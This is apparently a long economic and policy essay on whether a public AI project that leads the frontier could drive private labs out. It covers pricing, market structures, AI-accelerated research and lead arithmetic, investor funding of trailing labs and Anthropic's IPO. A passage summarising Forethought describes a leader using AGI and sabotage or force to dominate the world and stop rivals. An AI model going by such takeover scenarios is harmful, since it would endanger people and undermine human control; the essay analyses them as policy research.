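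Most customers were paying up to ten times as much for models that were no better on the index. They may have noticed differences in quality that the tests don't measure, or cared about privacy, support or a familiar name. A public project that sold its model at cost would face the same reluctance to switch. But if its model were both the cheapest and the best, it would have an advantage that open-weight developers have lacked.

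Small price cuts seem to win little extra business. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts the price of a model by 10 percent, customers' use of the model through that provider rises by slightly more than 10 percent, so its revenue hardly changes. They base this on day-to-day differences between companies selling the same model. A large, permanent cut would give customers more reason to rebuild their software around the cheaper product, so the estimate probably understates how much usage a public project could gain from a lasting low price.

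A follower with a clearly weaker model can still win business if it charges much less than the leader. In a hypothetical case, a firm might choose the follower's model if it completes 65 percent of the firm's programming tasks at $1 per attempt, while the leader's model completes 85 percent at $10.

Suppose first that the firm can tell immediately whether a program works. If it tries the follower's cheap model first and sends only the failures to the leader, it pays $4.50 per task on average instead of $10. The follower completes 65 percent of the tasks but gets 22 percent of the money. The leader gets the rest, but its average revenue per task falls from $10 to $3.50.

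The answer changes if mistakes are hard to spot. The leader's model gets 15 percent of the tasks wrong, and the follower's gets 35 percent wrong. If each undetected mistake costs more than $45 to fix, the firm is better off using the leader's model for everything. Mistakes in a bank's payment system would easily cost more than that, while mistakes in a student's website probably wouldn't.

If a public project took the lead, labs behind it could still compete by selling cheaper models. Selling its best model at cost might not be enough to beat them, because a large model is expensive to run even without a profit margin. To also win customers with easy tasks, the project would have to offer small, cheap models alongside its best one, and the chips serving those customers would not be available for research.

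Private labs could also adjust their prices. In the Toulouse School of Economics' model of competition from open-weight models, low-value users move to the cheaper open-weight model and high-value users stay with the premium one, so the premium company cuts prices for the users in between. If the public model were both the best and the cheapest, high-value users would have a reason to move too, and private labs would have fewer customers to retain.

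### Four possible markets

Whether a public leader could gain market share also depends on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Today's market has features of several of them. Three companies have nearly equal scores, but customers pay a large premium for some models over others. The number of developers on OpenRouter doubled to 85 in 2025, but nearly all the new ones made open-weight models, and the number with closed models stayed at ten from April onwards.

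In the future that Gahntz calls Big AI, models remain different from one another and each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last. Of the four futures, only this one would justify the current valuations of frontier labs. A public project with the best model could take a large share of revenue because customers would pay for the difference. But it would have to spend on the scale of the private labs, which neither EFAI nor the Korean project can do. Second place would also be valuable, so followers would have good reason to keep training.

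In the Brent Crude AI future, named after a benchmark grade of oil, models are interchangeable but still expensive to build. A public project with a model only as good as the private labs' could take market share by charging less, as a state oil company could. Private labs would struggle to recover the cost of frontier training if a government sold an equivalent product at cost. Of the four futures, this one gives a well-funded public project the best chance of making private labs stop that training.

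In Generic AI, building models becomes cheap as well, and Gahntz compares them to medicines whose patents have expired. A public model could find many users, but so could dozens of others, and none would earn much. Some labs might give up frontier training in this market, but they would probably do so with or without a public competitor.

In Specialized Frontiers, general models are largely interchangeable, and lasting advantages come from private data and close ties to an industry. A public project could lead in fields where governments hold the best data. For instance, a national health service could train a model on millions of patient records that no private lab is allowed to see. The project might then win most hospitals as customers while private labs kept competing in law, finance and engineering.

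## What happens to a lead when AI speeds up AI research

The earlier examples mostly assumed that developers work at a steady pace. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the developer with the best model may also improve its models fastest, and a modest lead could grow until no follower can close it. This depends mainly on whether followers get the same help from AI. If they do, the gap in capability widens, but the lead in months stays the same.

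### The arithmetic of a faster leader

Suppose a public project and a private lab progress at the same pace, with the project six months ahead, until the project's AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. Over the next year, the project makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace. If the lab never speeds up, it makes 12 months' worth, and the project's lead grows by a month every month, from 6 months to 18. The lab would then need 18 months to reach the level the project has at the end of that year.

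If the lab's AI reaches the same threshold six months after the project's did, the lab's pace doubles too. By then the project's lead has grown to 12 months of progress at the old pace, and it stays that size. But the lab can now make that much progress in six months, so it is still only six months behind.

| What happens to the follower | Gap after a year (old-pace months) | Time it then needs to reach the leader's level |
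|---|---|---|
| It never speeds up | 18 | 18 months |
| It doubles its pace six months after the leader does | 12 | 6 months |
| It does the same, and each developer's pace doubles again every six months | 24 | 6 months |
| It works 50 percent faster from the start, using research AI that the leader sells | 12 | 8 months |
| It doubles its pace from the start, using research AI that the leader sells | 6 | 3 months |

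If the follower goes through the same speed-up six months after the leader, the lead stays at six months even if the speed-up keeps rising, but the gap in capability grows much larger. The lead in months matters most if the leader wants to pause for safety work, because it determines how soon the follower catches up. Customers are more likely to care about the gap in capability, and a model that is behind by what used to be 24 months of progress might be very hard to sell. A lab six months behind might therefore quit after both developers had sped up, even though it would have kept competing at the old pace.

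The leader's lead in months grows when the follower can't get the full research speed-up from AI. A public project that wanted its lead to grow would have to keep its best research AI to itself. Selling that AI could cut a six-month lead to three months. Private labs face the same choice when a public project is behind them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

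Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

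METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But the AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training. So far, Anthropic's gain has come from AI working with its researchers.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions are at least weak evidence that Anthropic's rivals don't yet have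 all of its methods, though companies withhold many things out of caution.

A speed-up can also go unnoticed for months. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A public project that planned around Anthropic's public statement would have underestimated how fast it had to move.

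Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's work. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and larger training runs, so if the runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

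Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, no matter how many. If she is right, a public project can't make up for weaker research AI by hiring more researchers. It would need comparable AI of its own or access to a lab's internal models, which is another reason to hire a lab as a contractor.

### How many months would be decisive

Forecasters have not agreed on how large a lead would decide the race, partly because they disagree about how fast automated research would go. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an advantage decisive if it would let the leader dominate the world. If AGI quickly led to much more capable AI, the first project to build AGI might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries, or use sabotage or force to stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought doesn't say how many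 months' lead this would take, which would depend on how fast progress was, how long it lasted and how much the leader needed from outsiders.

A lab stopped by sabotage or force would not have lost in the market. Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely than a government to reach this position, because the company's own government could notice and take it over. A public project might therefore gain the lead by taking over the leading lab rather than by outcompeting private labs.

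A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software so fast that each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives numerical estimates of how much progress such an explosion would produce in a short time.

| Progress, at the earlier pace | Chance of making it in a year or less | Chance of making it in four months or less |
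|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

If a follower's intelligence explosion begins only when it reaches the level at which the leader's began, a four-month lead would give the leader about a 40 percent chance of making three years' worth of progress, as much as separated GPT-4 from GPT-5.4 Pro, before the follower's explosion started. By this estimate, a lead not much longer than those in today's market could produce a very large gap in capability. The follower could still go through the same explosion four months later, unless the leader used its advantage to prevent it.

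The scenario *AI 2027* imagines a similar situation, in which a fictional American leader automates more and more of its own research while its rivals are three to nine months behind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare the scenario with METR's findings. They calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 percent. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

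The European and Korean projects are also due to start in 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, both would still be setting up while the leading labs automated their research.

Other researchers expect slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the update. Erdil gives around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave a public project time to train many generations of models before then.

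### Computing limits and harder problems

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, ten times the labour makes research only about 3.2 times as productive. Ten times the chips with the original labour would have the same effect. A public project with weaker research AI could therefore compensate with more chips, though not on budgets like EFAI's or Korea's.

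The calculation also assumes that extra labour always helps. If every available chip is already running useful experiments, more AI researchers may mostly produce a longer queue of ideas to test.

It's unclear from Anthropic's own figures how much the bottlenecks limit research. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note METR published in July, Thomas Kwa reasons that if researchers had spent half their time coding and couldn't speed up the rest of their work, they could have used at most twice as much code. So either the other work limits them less than this assumes, or much of the new code is less useful than the old. Kwa assumes the new code is as good as the old and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. In a discussion of the note, one reader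 suggested that faster coding might let a team test more ideas without making each idea any more likely to be good.

Diminishing returns could also end the speed-up. As the easy improvements run out, AI has to help more and more to keep research going at the faster pace. Suppose that each developer works at double speed until it has made the progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, then returns to that pace. The gap rises from 6 months of old-pace progress to 12, stays there for six months, and is back at 6 eighteen months after the leader first sped up. The leader is six calendar months ahead throughout, but it has a limited time to use the larger gap. If progress stopped at some level, the follower would catch up six months after the leader got there.

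*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against an early end to the speed-up, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Estimates for a software intelligence explosion are also rough. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the researchers who built it put little faith in the specific figures.

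### Leads that outsiders can't see

Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

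Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic was heavily using a model it called Model 2 for coding, longer tasks and producing data, and had no plans to release it. The company said the model was noticeably better for many internal tasks, but a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. Outside developers had to do the same work with weaker models, so the hidden lead could also help Anthropic improve faster.

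Counting unreleased models also changes the measured pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change. Including the internal models makes the acceleration much harder to dismiss, and it raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

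A public project could lead the market and still trail the labs. Suppose a lab's internal model is eight months ahead of its best product, and the project releases a model three months ahead of that product. The project then has the best model anyone can buy, but it is five months behind the lab's internal model. If the labs stopped releasing their strongest models, the project might take first place on every public index without having gained on them.

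A secret public lead, like the defence ministry's in the earlier example, deters nobody. The ministry could reveal part of its lead without releasing the model by publishing a series of new proofs, which mathematicians can check without the model. The proofs would show that the model was very good at mathematics, but not how many months rivals would need to match it or whether it was equally good at AI research.

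An outside evaluator could say more if the project gave it access. But rivals would have to trust the evaluator, and detailed evidence of the project's methods might help them catch up. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for that reason. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which bases this conclusion on METR's tests of public models.

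### Whether a visible lead discourages rivals or alarms them

If the public project were visibly ahead, private labs could conclude that they can't catch up profitably, as in the quitting rule. They would have more reason to think so if the project were accelerating and kept its best research AI in-house, because each month of delay would leave them further behind.

Foreign governments may keep racing after a company would give up. A company that comes second loses money, but a government might expect a rival with a decisive advantage to threaten its independence, and giving up wouldn't remove that threat. In the earlier example with commercial prices, a follower that valued the loss of its independence at $500 billion would keep going until the lead reached about 25 months, instead of 17.5.

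Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that countries outside a project might steal its models, take shortcuts on safety or even launch military strikes to stop it from dominating them. Discussing a single Western project, Forethought adds that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American development. A centralised project would probably be harder to steal from than several labs, but China would have more reason to try. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab soon built an AI that outperformed human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe. China would then need only the chips and time to use it, so the theft could wipe out much of a lead that had taken years to build.

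These reactions depend partly on how the project treats outsiders. Forethought recommends giving other countries major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal that an international project restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Forethought thinks this could win industry support and make others less eager to race, though it isn't sure that developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones. Private labs could then keep improving many of their products, but only a legal restriction would keep them from automating their research.

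No one has tested whether rivals would react this way to a public AI leader. In the laboratory experiments, followers gave up when they were far behind, but they risked at most a few dollars and could quit safely. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how a private lab in the project's own country would react than to how a foreign government would. A large, visible public lead might well persuade some domestic labs to stop while making the international race more dangerous. If the project had announced a long pause for safety work, a frightened rival would also know when to speed up its own work.

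## Do investors keep funding labs that trail

Between May 2024 and January 2026, investors put more than $40 billion into five labs that trailed the leaders or had not yet released a model, though about three quarters of it went to xAI. Six other labs gave up frontier training in 2024 and 2025. Most stopped because they couldn't afford it or couldn't charge enough for their models once cheap or free models could do the same job. None stopped mainly because a single rival had pulled too far ahead.

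### Followers that raised money

| Lab | Date | Raised | Valuation | Capability at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion | Behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | About $50 billion | Still behind, but with a very large computing cluster |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | $230 billion | Behind, after a brief lead in July 2025 |
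| Mistral | June 2024 | €600 million | €5.8 billion | Behind the best American models |
| Mistral | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | Well behind |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | About $5 billion | No model released |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | No model released |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | No model released |
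| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | No frontier model released |

xAI's valuation rose while its models slipped back. In September 2025, after OpenAI had overtaken Grok 4 on Epoch's index, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported a new round on the word of an unnamed source. By January, Grok 4 was almost seven points behind OpenAI's best model (xAI had released an update in between), and investors paid more than before. Sacra puts xAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, excluding advertising on Musk's social network X, at about $500 million. The January investors therefore valued the company at 460 times its revenue, which makes sense only as a bet on what it might become.

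Some of those investors had other reasons to take part. According to StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026), they included Nvidia and Cisco, which sell equipment for AI data centres and could expect xAI to spend some of the money on their products. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, also joined the round, so governments are already funding trailing private labs as shareholders.

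SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI four weeks later for $250 billion in shares. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. The purchase also changed who decides whether xAI gets money. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, anyone who wanted to own part of the rocket business had to fund the AI lab as well.

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI had little to show investors except their founders. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with a promise to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. Its first product, in October 2025, was a tool for adapting other developers' open-weight models, which isn't frontier training. Reflection AI, founded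 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, presented itself as an American answer to DeepSeek, using a foreign competitor's success to argue for funding another lab that trailed.

Two billion dollars would cover less than five weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the second quarter of 2026, and xAI's $20 billion almost eleven months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rounds from 2025, when training cost less, but it suggests that most of these investors were paying for research teams that might find something new, and that only xAI's were paying for training runs on the leaders' scale.

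The table probably also makes raising money look easier than it was. A lab that fails to find investors seldom announces it.

Mistral, based in Paris, had customers and a place in European politics. ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's 2025 funding round, and France's state investment bank also took part. Mistral needed such backers partly because Europe has much less private money for growing companies than the United States. Toma (2026), in *What Anthropic’s IPO Really Means for Europe*, puts late-stage venture investment in 2024 at about $21 billion in Europe and $133 billion in the United States.

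### Meta's profits

Meta can trail for years without asking investors to fund its lab. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI lab. Meta's profit that year was about $60 billion, nearly all from advertising.

Shareholders objected to Meta's spending, and its shares fell 11 percent in one day in October 2025 when the company said it would spend even more on data centres and chips the following year. In January 2026 it set that spending at $115 to 135 billion, up from $72 billion. Other shareholders could sell their shares but could not change the plan, because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls most of the votes.

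Even Meta's profits may not cover all its spending. Kitson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* that both Meta and Google are now seeking outside capital for their data centres. But lenders to Meta look mainly at its advertising income, which a public project with a better model would do little to reduce.

### Labs that left frontier training

| Lab | What it gave up | What happened next | Main cause |
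|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (March 2024) | Its founders, most of its staff and its plans for larger models | Sells AI to businesses | Money |
| Adept (June 2024) | Its own general-purpose models | A small team stayed with the company, and the founders' group at Amazon released a web-browsing agent in 2025 | Money |
| Character.AI (August 2024) | Training large models from scratch | Runs its chatbot service on other developers' models | Money, helped by good alternatives |
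| Aleph Alpha (September 2024) | Competing in general-purpose language models | Sells software for using AI to companies and public bodies | Low second-place value |
| 01.AI (January 2025) | Training the largest models | Builds business tools on DeepSeek's models | Money, then free models |
| Baichuan (2025) | General-purpose models | Develops medical AI on top of Alibaba's open-weight models | Free models and a lack of focus |

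Inflection was close to the frontier when it stopped competing there. It had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 it released a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training computation. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and much of the staff. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but brought in very little money, and the company faced much larger bills. Its new chief executive later said it would not compete to build the next generation of models. Lack of money explains this exit better than lack of capability.

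Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, publicly gave the same reason. It said that continuing to develop its own models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several colleagues and licensed its technology.

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, who talked to invented characters. The company said it changed its plan because better models were now available from others, and it could use them alongside its own. Its interim chief executive later told the *Financial Times* that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology and hired the founders, one of whom later helped lead work on Gemini.

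In all three American cases, the people who left joined a larger company. The number of frontier labs fell, but the researchers stayed in the race and had more chips. A public project that wanted to slow the race would gain little from exits like these.

Aleph Alpha, a German company, left the frontier race because trailing the leaders earned too little. It had announced more than $500 million of funding in November 2023, though much of that was research money and expected orders rather than equity investment. Less than a year later, its founder Jonas Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. Its customers cared about keeping control of their data, and Aleph Alpha could offer them that with any company's model.

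01.AI began to pull back before DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight reasoning model to which people often attribute the Chinese exits. R1 came out on 20 January 2025. About two weeks earlier, 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had confirmed that the company was moving much of its training team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba, because only large technology companies could afford to keep chasing the biggest models. DeepSeek had released a strong free model in late December, which may have contributed to the move. R1 probably made the decision final, and in March 01.AI launched a business platform that used DeepSeek's models.

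Free models had a clearer effect on Baichuan. In July 2024 it raised 5 billion yuan (about $690 million) from investors that included Alibaba, Tencent and funds backed by the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Baichuan still dropped out of the race, despite its state-backed shareholders. In April 2025 its founder told the staff that the company had spread itself too thinly and would concentrate on medicine. That August it released a medical model built on one of Alibaba's free models, so it no longer had to pay for the most expensive stage of training.

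Other Chinese developers faced the same free competition and stayed in the market. Moonshot raised about $500 million at the end of 2025 and later produced some of the best open-weight models. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised more than $1 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek's releases reduced what these labs could charge, but also showed them how to build better models cheaply. A public project that gave its model away might similarly drive out weaker trailing labs and help the stronger ones.

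The leaders contributed to all these exits, because their spending determined how much money a follower needed to keep up. This differs from the patent-race models, where a follower quits because it can't overtake the leader. A lab with no money for its next training run has to stop even if it has a fair chance of winning.

### What DeepSeek did to investment

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Shareholders reasoned that if good models were that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer chips.

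The companies buying the chips didn't act as if they agreed. The table shows their capital spending in billions of dollars. Most of it goes on data centres and equipment.

| Company | 2024 | Plan for 2025, soon after the fall | Actual 2025 | Plan for 2026, early that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 52.5 | 75 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | 83 | 100 | 131 | About 200 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 | 115–135 |

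All three spent more in 2025 than they had planned just after the fall, and Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July. Investors also kept funding private labs. In March 2025, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

A steep fall in share prices is therefore a poor sign that labs are about to leave the frontier. But DeepSeek did only part of what a public leader might do. It roughly matched a model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, at a much lower price. OpenAI and Google could still offer something better to customers who would pay for it. A public project with both the best model and the lowest price would be harder to compete with, and no private company has faced that combination for long.

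### A follower that overtook

Anthropic is the best example of why investors back a lab in second place. In March 2025, its valuation was about a fifth of OpenAI's. By May 2026, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*). That exceeded OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's valuation had grown almost sixteenfold in fourteen months, though new shares had diluted the early investors' stakes.

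In the months that followed, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent to 45 percent, and Kitson reports that the valuation shareholders had in mind fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.5 trillion in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. A few months of weaker models seem to have contributed to a fall of about a quarter in the expected valuation, but they didn't cut off the company's funding.

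Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The share price rose 17 percent on the first day. It fell below $83 within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by 4 December it was about 45 percent above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026).

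Existing shareholders also sold some of their stock in the offering, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from those sales. But Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had already raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion.

That money would give Anthropic time to respond if a public leader took its customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it lost half its revenue to a public project and its costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $9 billion a quarter, and the $131 billion would last more than three years. If its costs also doubled, the money would last about fifteen months.

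Anthropic's costs will probably rise a great deal because it has committed to so much computing power. Rijo reports commitments of $895 billion in the amended filing. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, as Mills (2026) describes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A lab in that position may keep training because it has to pay for the chips anyway, then stop suddenly when it runs out of cash.

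New shareholders have little power to make the company stop frontier training. The seven founders will jointly hold 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial interest in the company will choose most of the board. Shareholders who lost faith could sell, which would make the next funding round more expensive, but they couldn't vote to end the training.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

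Companies selling shares must disclose risks to buyers, so Anthropic's filing is a good place to look for fear of a government-backed competitor. Mills counts almost 70,000 words of risk factors in it. The risks that *The China Clause* (Mills, Kitson and Zhou, 2026) picks out from them don't include such a competitor. The filing may mention one somewhere, but evidently not prominently.

Anthropic warns that competitors in countries with looser rules could develop and sell AI faster. It also warns that others could copy its models through distillation and that foreign states might steal the parameters. In these passages, governments appear as regulators, spies and customers. Investors who read them would learn much more about Chinese companies than about a European or American public project. That emphasis makes sense because today's public projects are too small to take much of Anthropic's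 business soon.

The American government is a more immediate danger to Anthropic's investors. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is fighting in court (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended the models for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated the government's power to stop Anthropic's sales as a problem for the IPO. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares five months later.

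Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's filing warned about nationalisation. Nolan lists it among the political risks, while Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the filing may leave out a forced takeover. The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays fair compensation. In Porcaro's simplest example, a government that seizes 100 million shares trading at $2 pays $200 million and controls the company.

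Investors would lose less if the government took over their lab at the market price than if the lab lost to a public project, which would pay them nothing. Both could also happen to the same lab. If a government's AI project had already driven down the lab's share price, the government might then buy the lab cheaply, although shareholders would surely ask a court for more. An investor worried about a public project taking the lead would have to allow for both risks.

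### Why investors back followers, and what a public leader would change

No public project has yet led in AI, so nobody has observed how investors treat a lab that trails one. We can only infer this from their reasons for funding labs that trail private leaders. They hope the lab will overtake the leader, earn well in second place, find a buyer, or win customers who want a supplier from their own country.

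In an invented example, a new lab has a 3 percent chance of overtaking the leader and becoming worth $500 billion, and a 30 percent chance of selling itself for $5 billion. Otherwise it is worth nothing. If investors ignore the delay before any payout and the dilution from later share issues, they should value the lab at $16.5 billion, including the cash they put in.

| Situation | Chance of overtaking | Value if it does | Expected value of a sale | Value today | Stake sold to raise $2 billion |
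|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private leader | 3% | $500 billion | $1.5 billion | $16.5 billion | 12% |
| Public leader that charges commercial prices | 1.5% | $500 billion | $1.5 billion | $9 billion | 22% |
| Public leader that sells at cost | 1.5% | $250 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.3 billion | 38% |
| The same, and nobody wants to buy the lab | 1.5% | $250 billion | Nothing | $3.8 billion | 53% |

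The lab can raise $2 billion in every row, though in the last one its founders would have to sell more than half the company. A lab that needs $10 billion can raise it only in the first row, because in the others the whole company would be worth less than that. A public leader might therefore leave many small research labs in business while stopping new investors from paying for very large training runs. Most of these labs would count as having left frontier training, but one might still discover a method that let it come back.

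The halved chance of overtaking in the table assumes that some private leaders fall back because they run out of money. OpenAI, for instance, depends on new investors to cover its losses, and a follower could benefit if those investors hesitated. A follower can't hope for the same from a public project, because a government can pay for its losses for as long as it wants to. But a new parliament might cut the project's budget, and an investor who expected that would fund a follower until the next election to see whether it happened.

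Of the reasons investors fund trailing labs, the revenue a second-place lab can earn has the most money behind it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer because firms build products such as Claude Code into the way they write software. Even so, according to Kitson, Anthropic made more than 80 percent of its revenue in one recent quarter from models less than six months old. Customers may stay with a supplier, but they seem to expect it to keep releasing new models. A lab that stopped frontier training to save money could soon lose much of its income unless it could sell another developer's new models.

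A public leader selling at cost would reduce the income from those new models but might not end it. Investors have kept funding labs even as prices fell steeply, mainly because usage grew so quickly. If the public model were both the cheapest and the best, they might instead fund labs that adapt it for particular industries, which takes far less capital.

Investors can still get their money back when a lab fails if a larger company makes a deal with it. Google's payment allowed Character.AI to buy out its shareholders at about two and a half times the company's 2023 valuation. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. A public project would be unlikely to buy its rivals. It might hire their researchers instead, which would leave the shareholders with nothing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could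 still buy trailing labs, but any of them that expected to use the public model would have less need for another team.

A project that planned to hire a whole lab as its contractor would have the opposite effect. MacAskill's plan names three candidates for that role. Investors might keep funding all three in the hope that the government would choose theirs, since the winner would gain a very wealthy customer. The government could limit this by choosing early and announcing that the choice was final.

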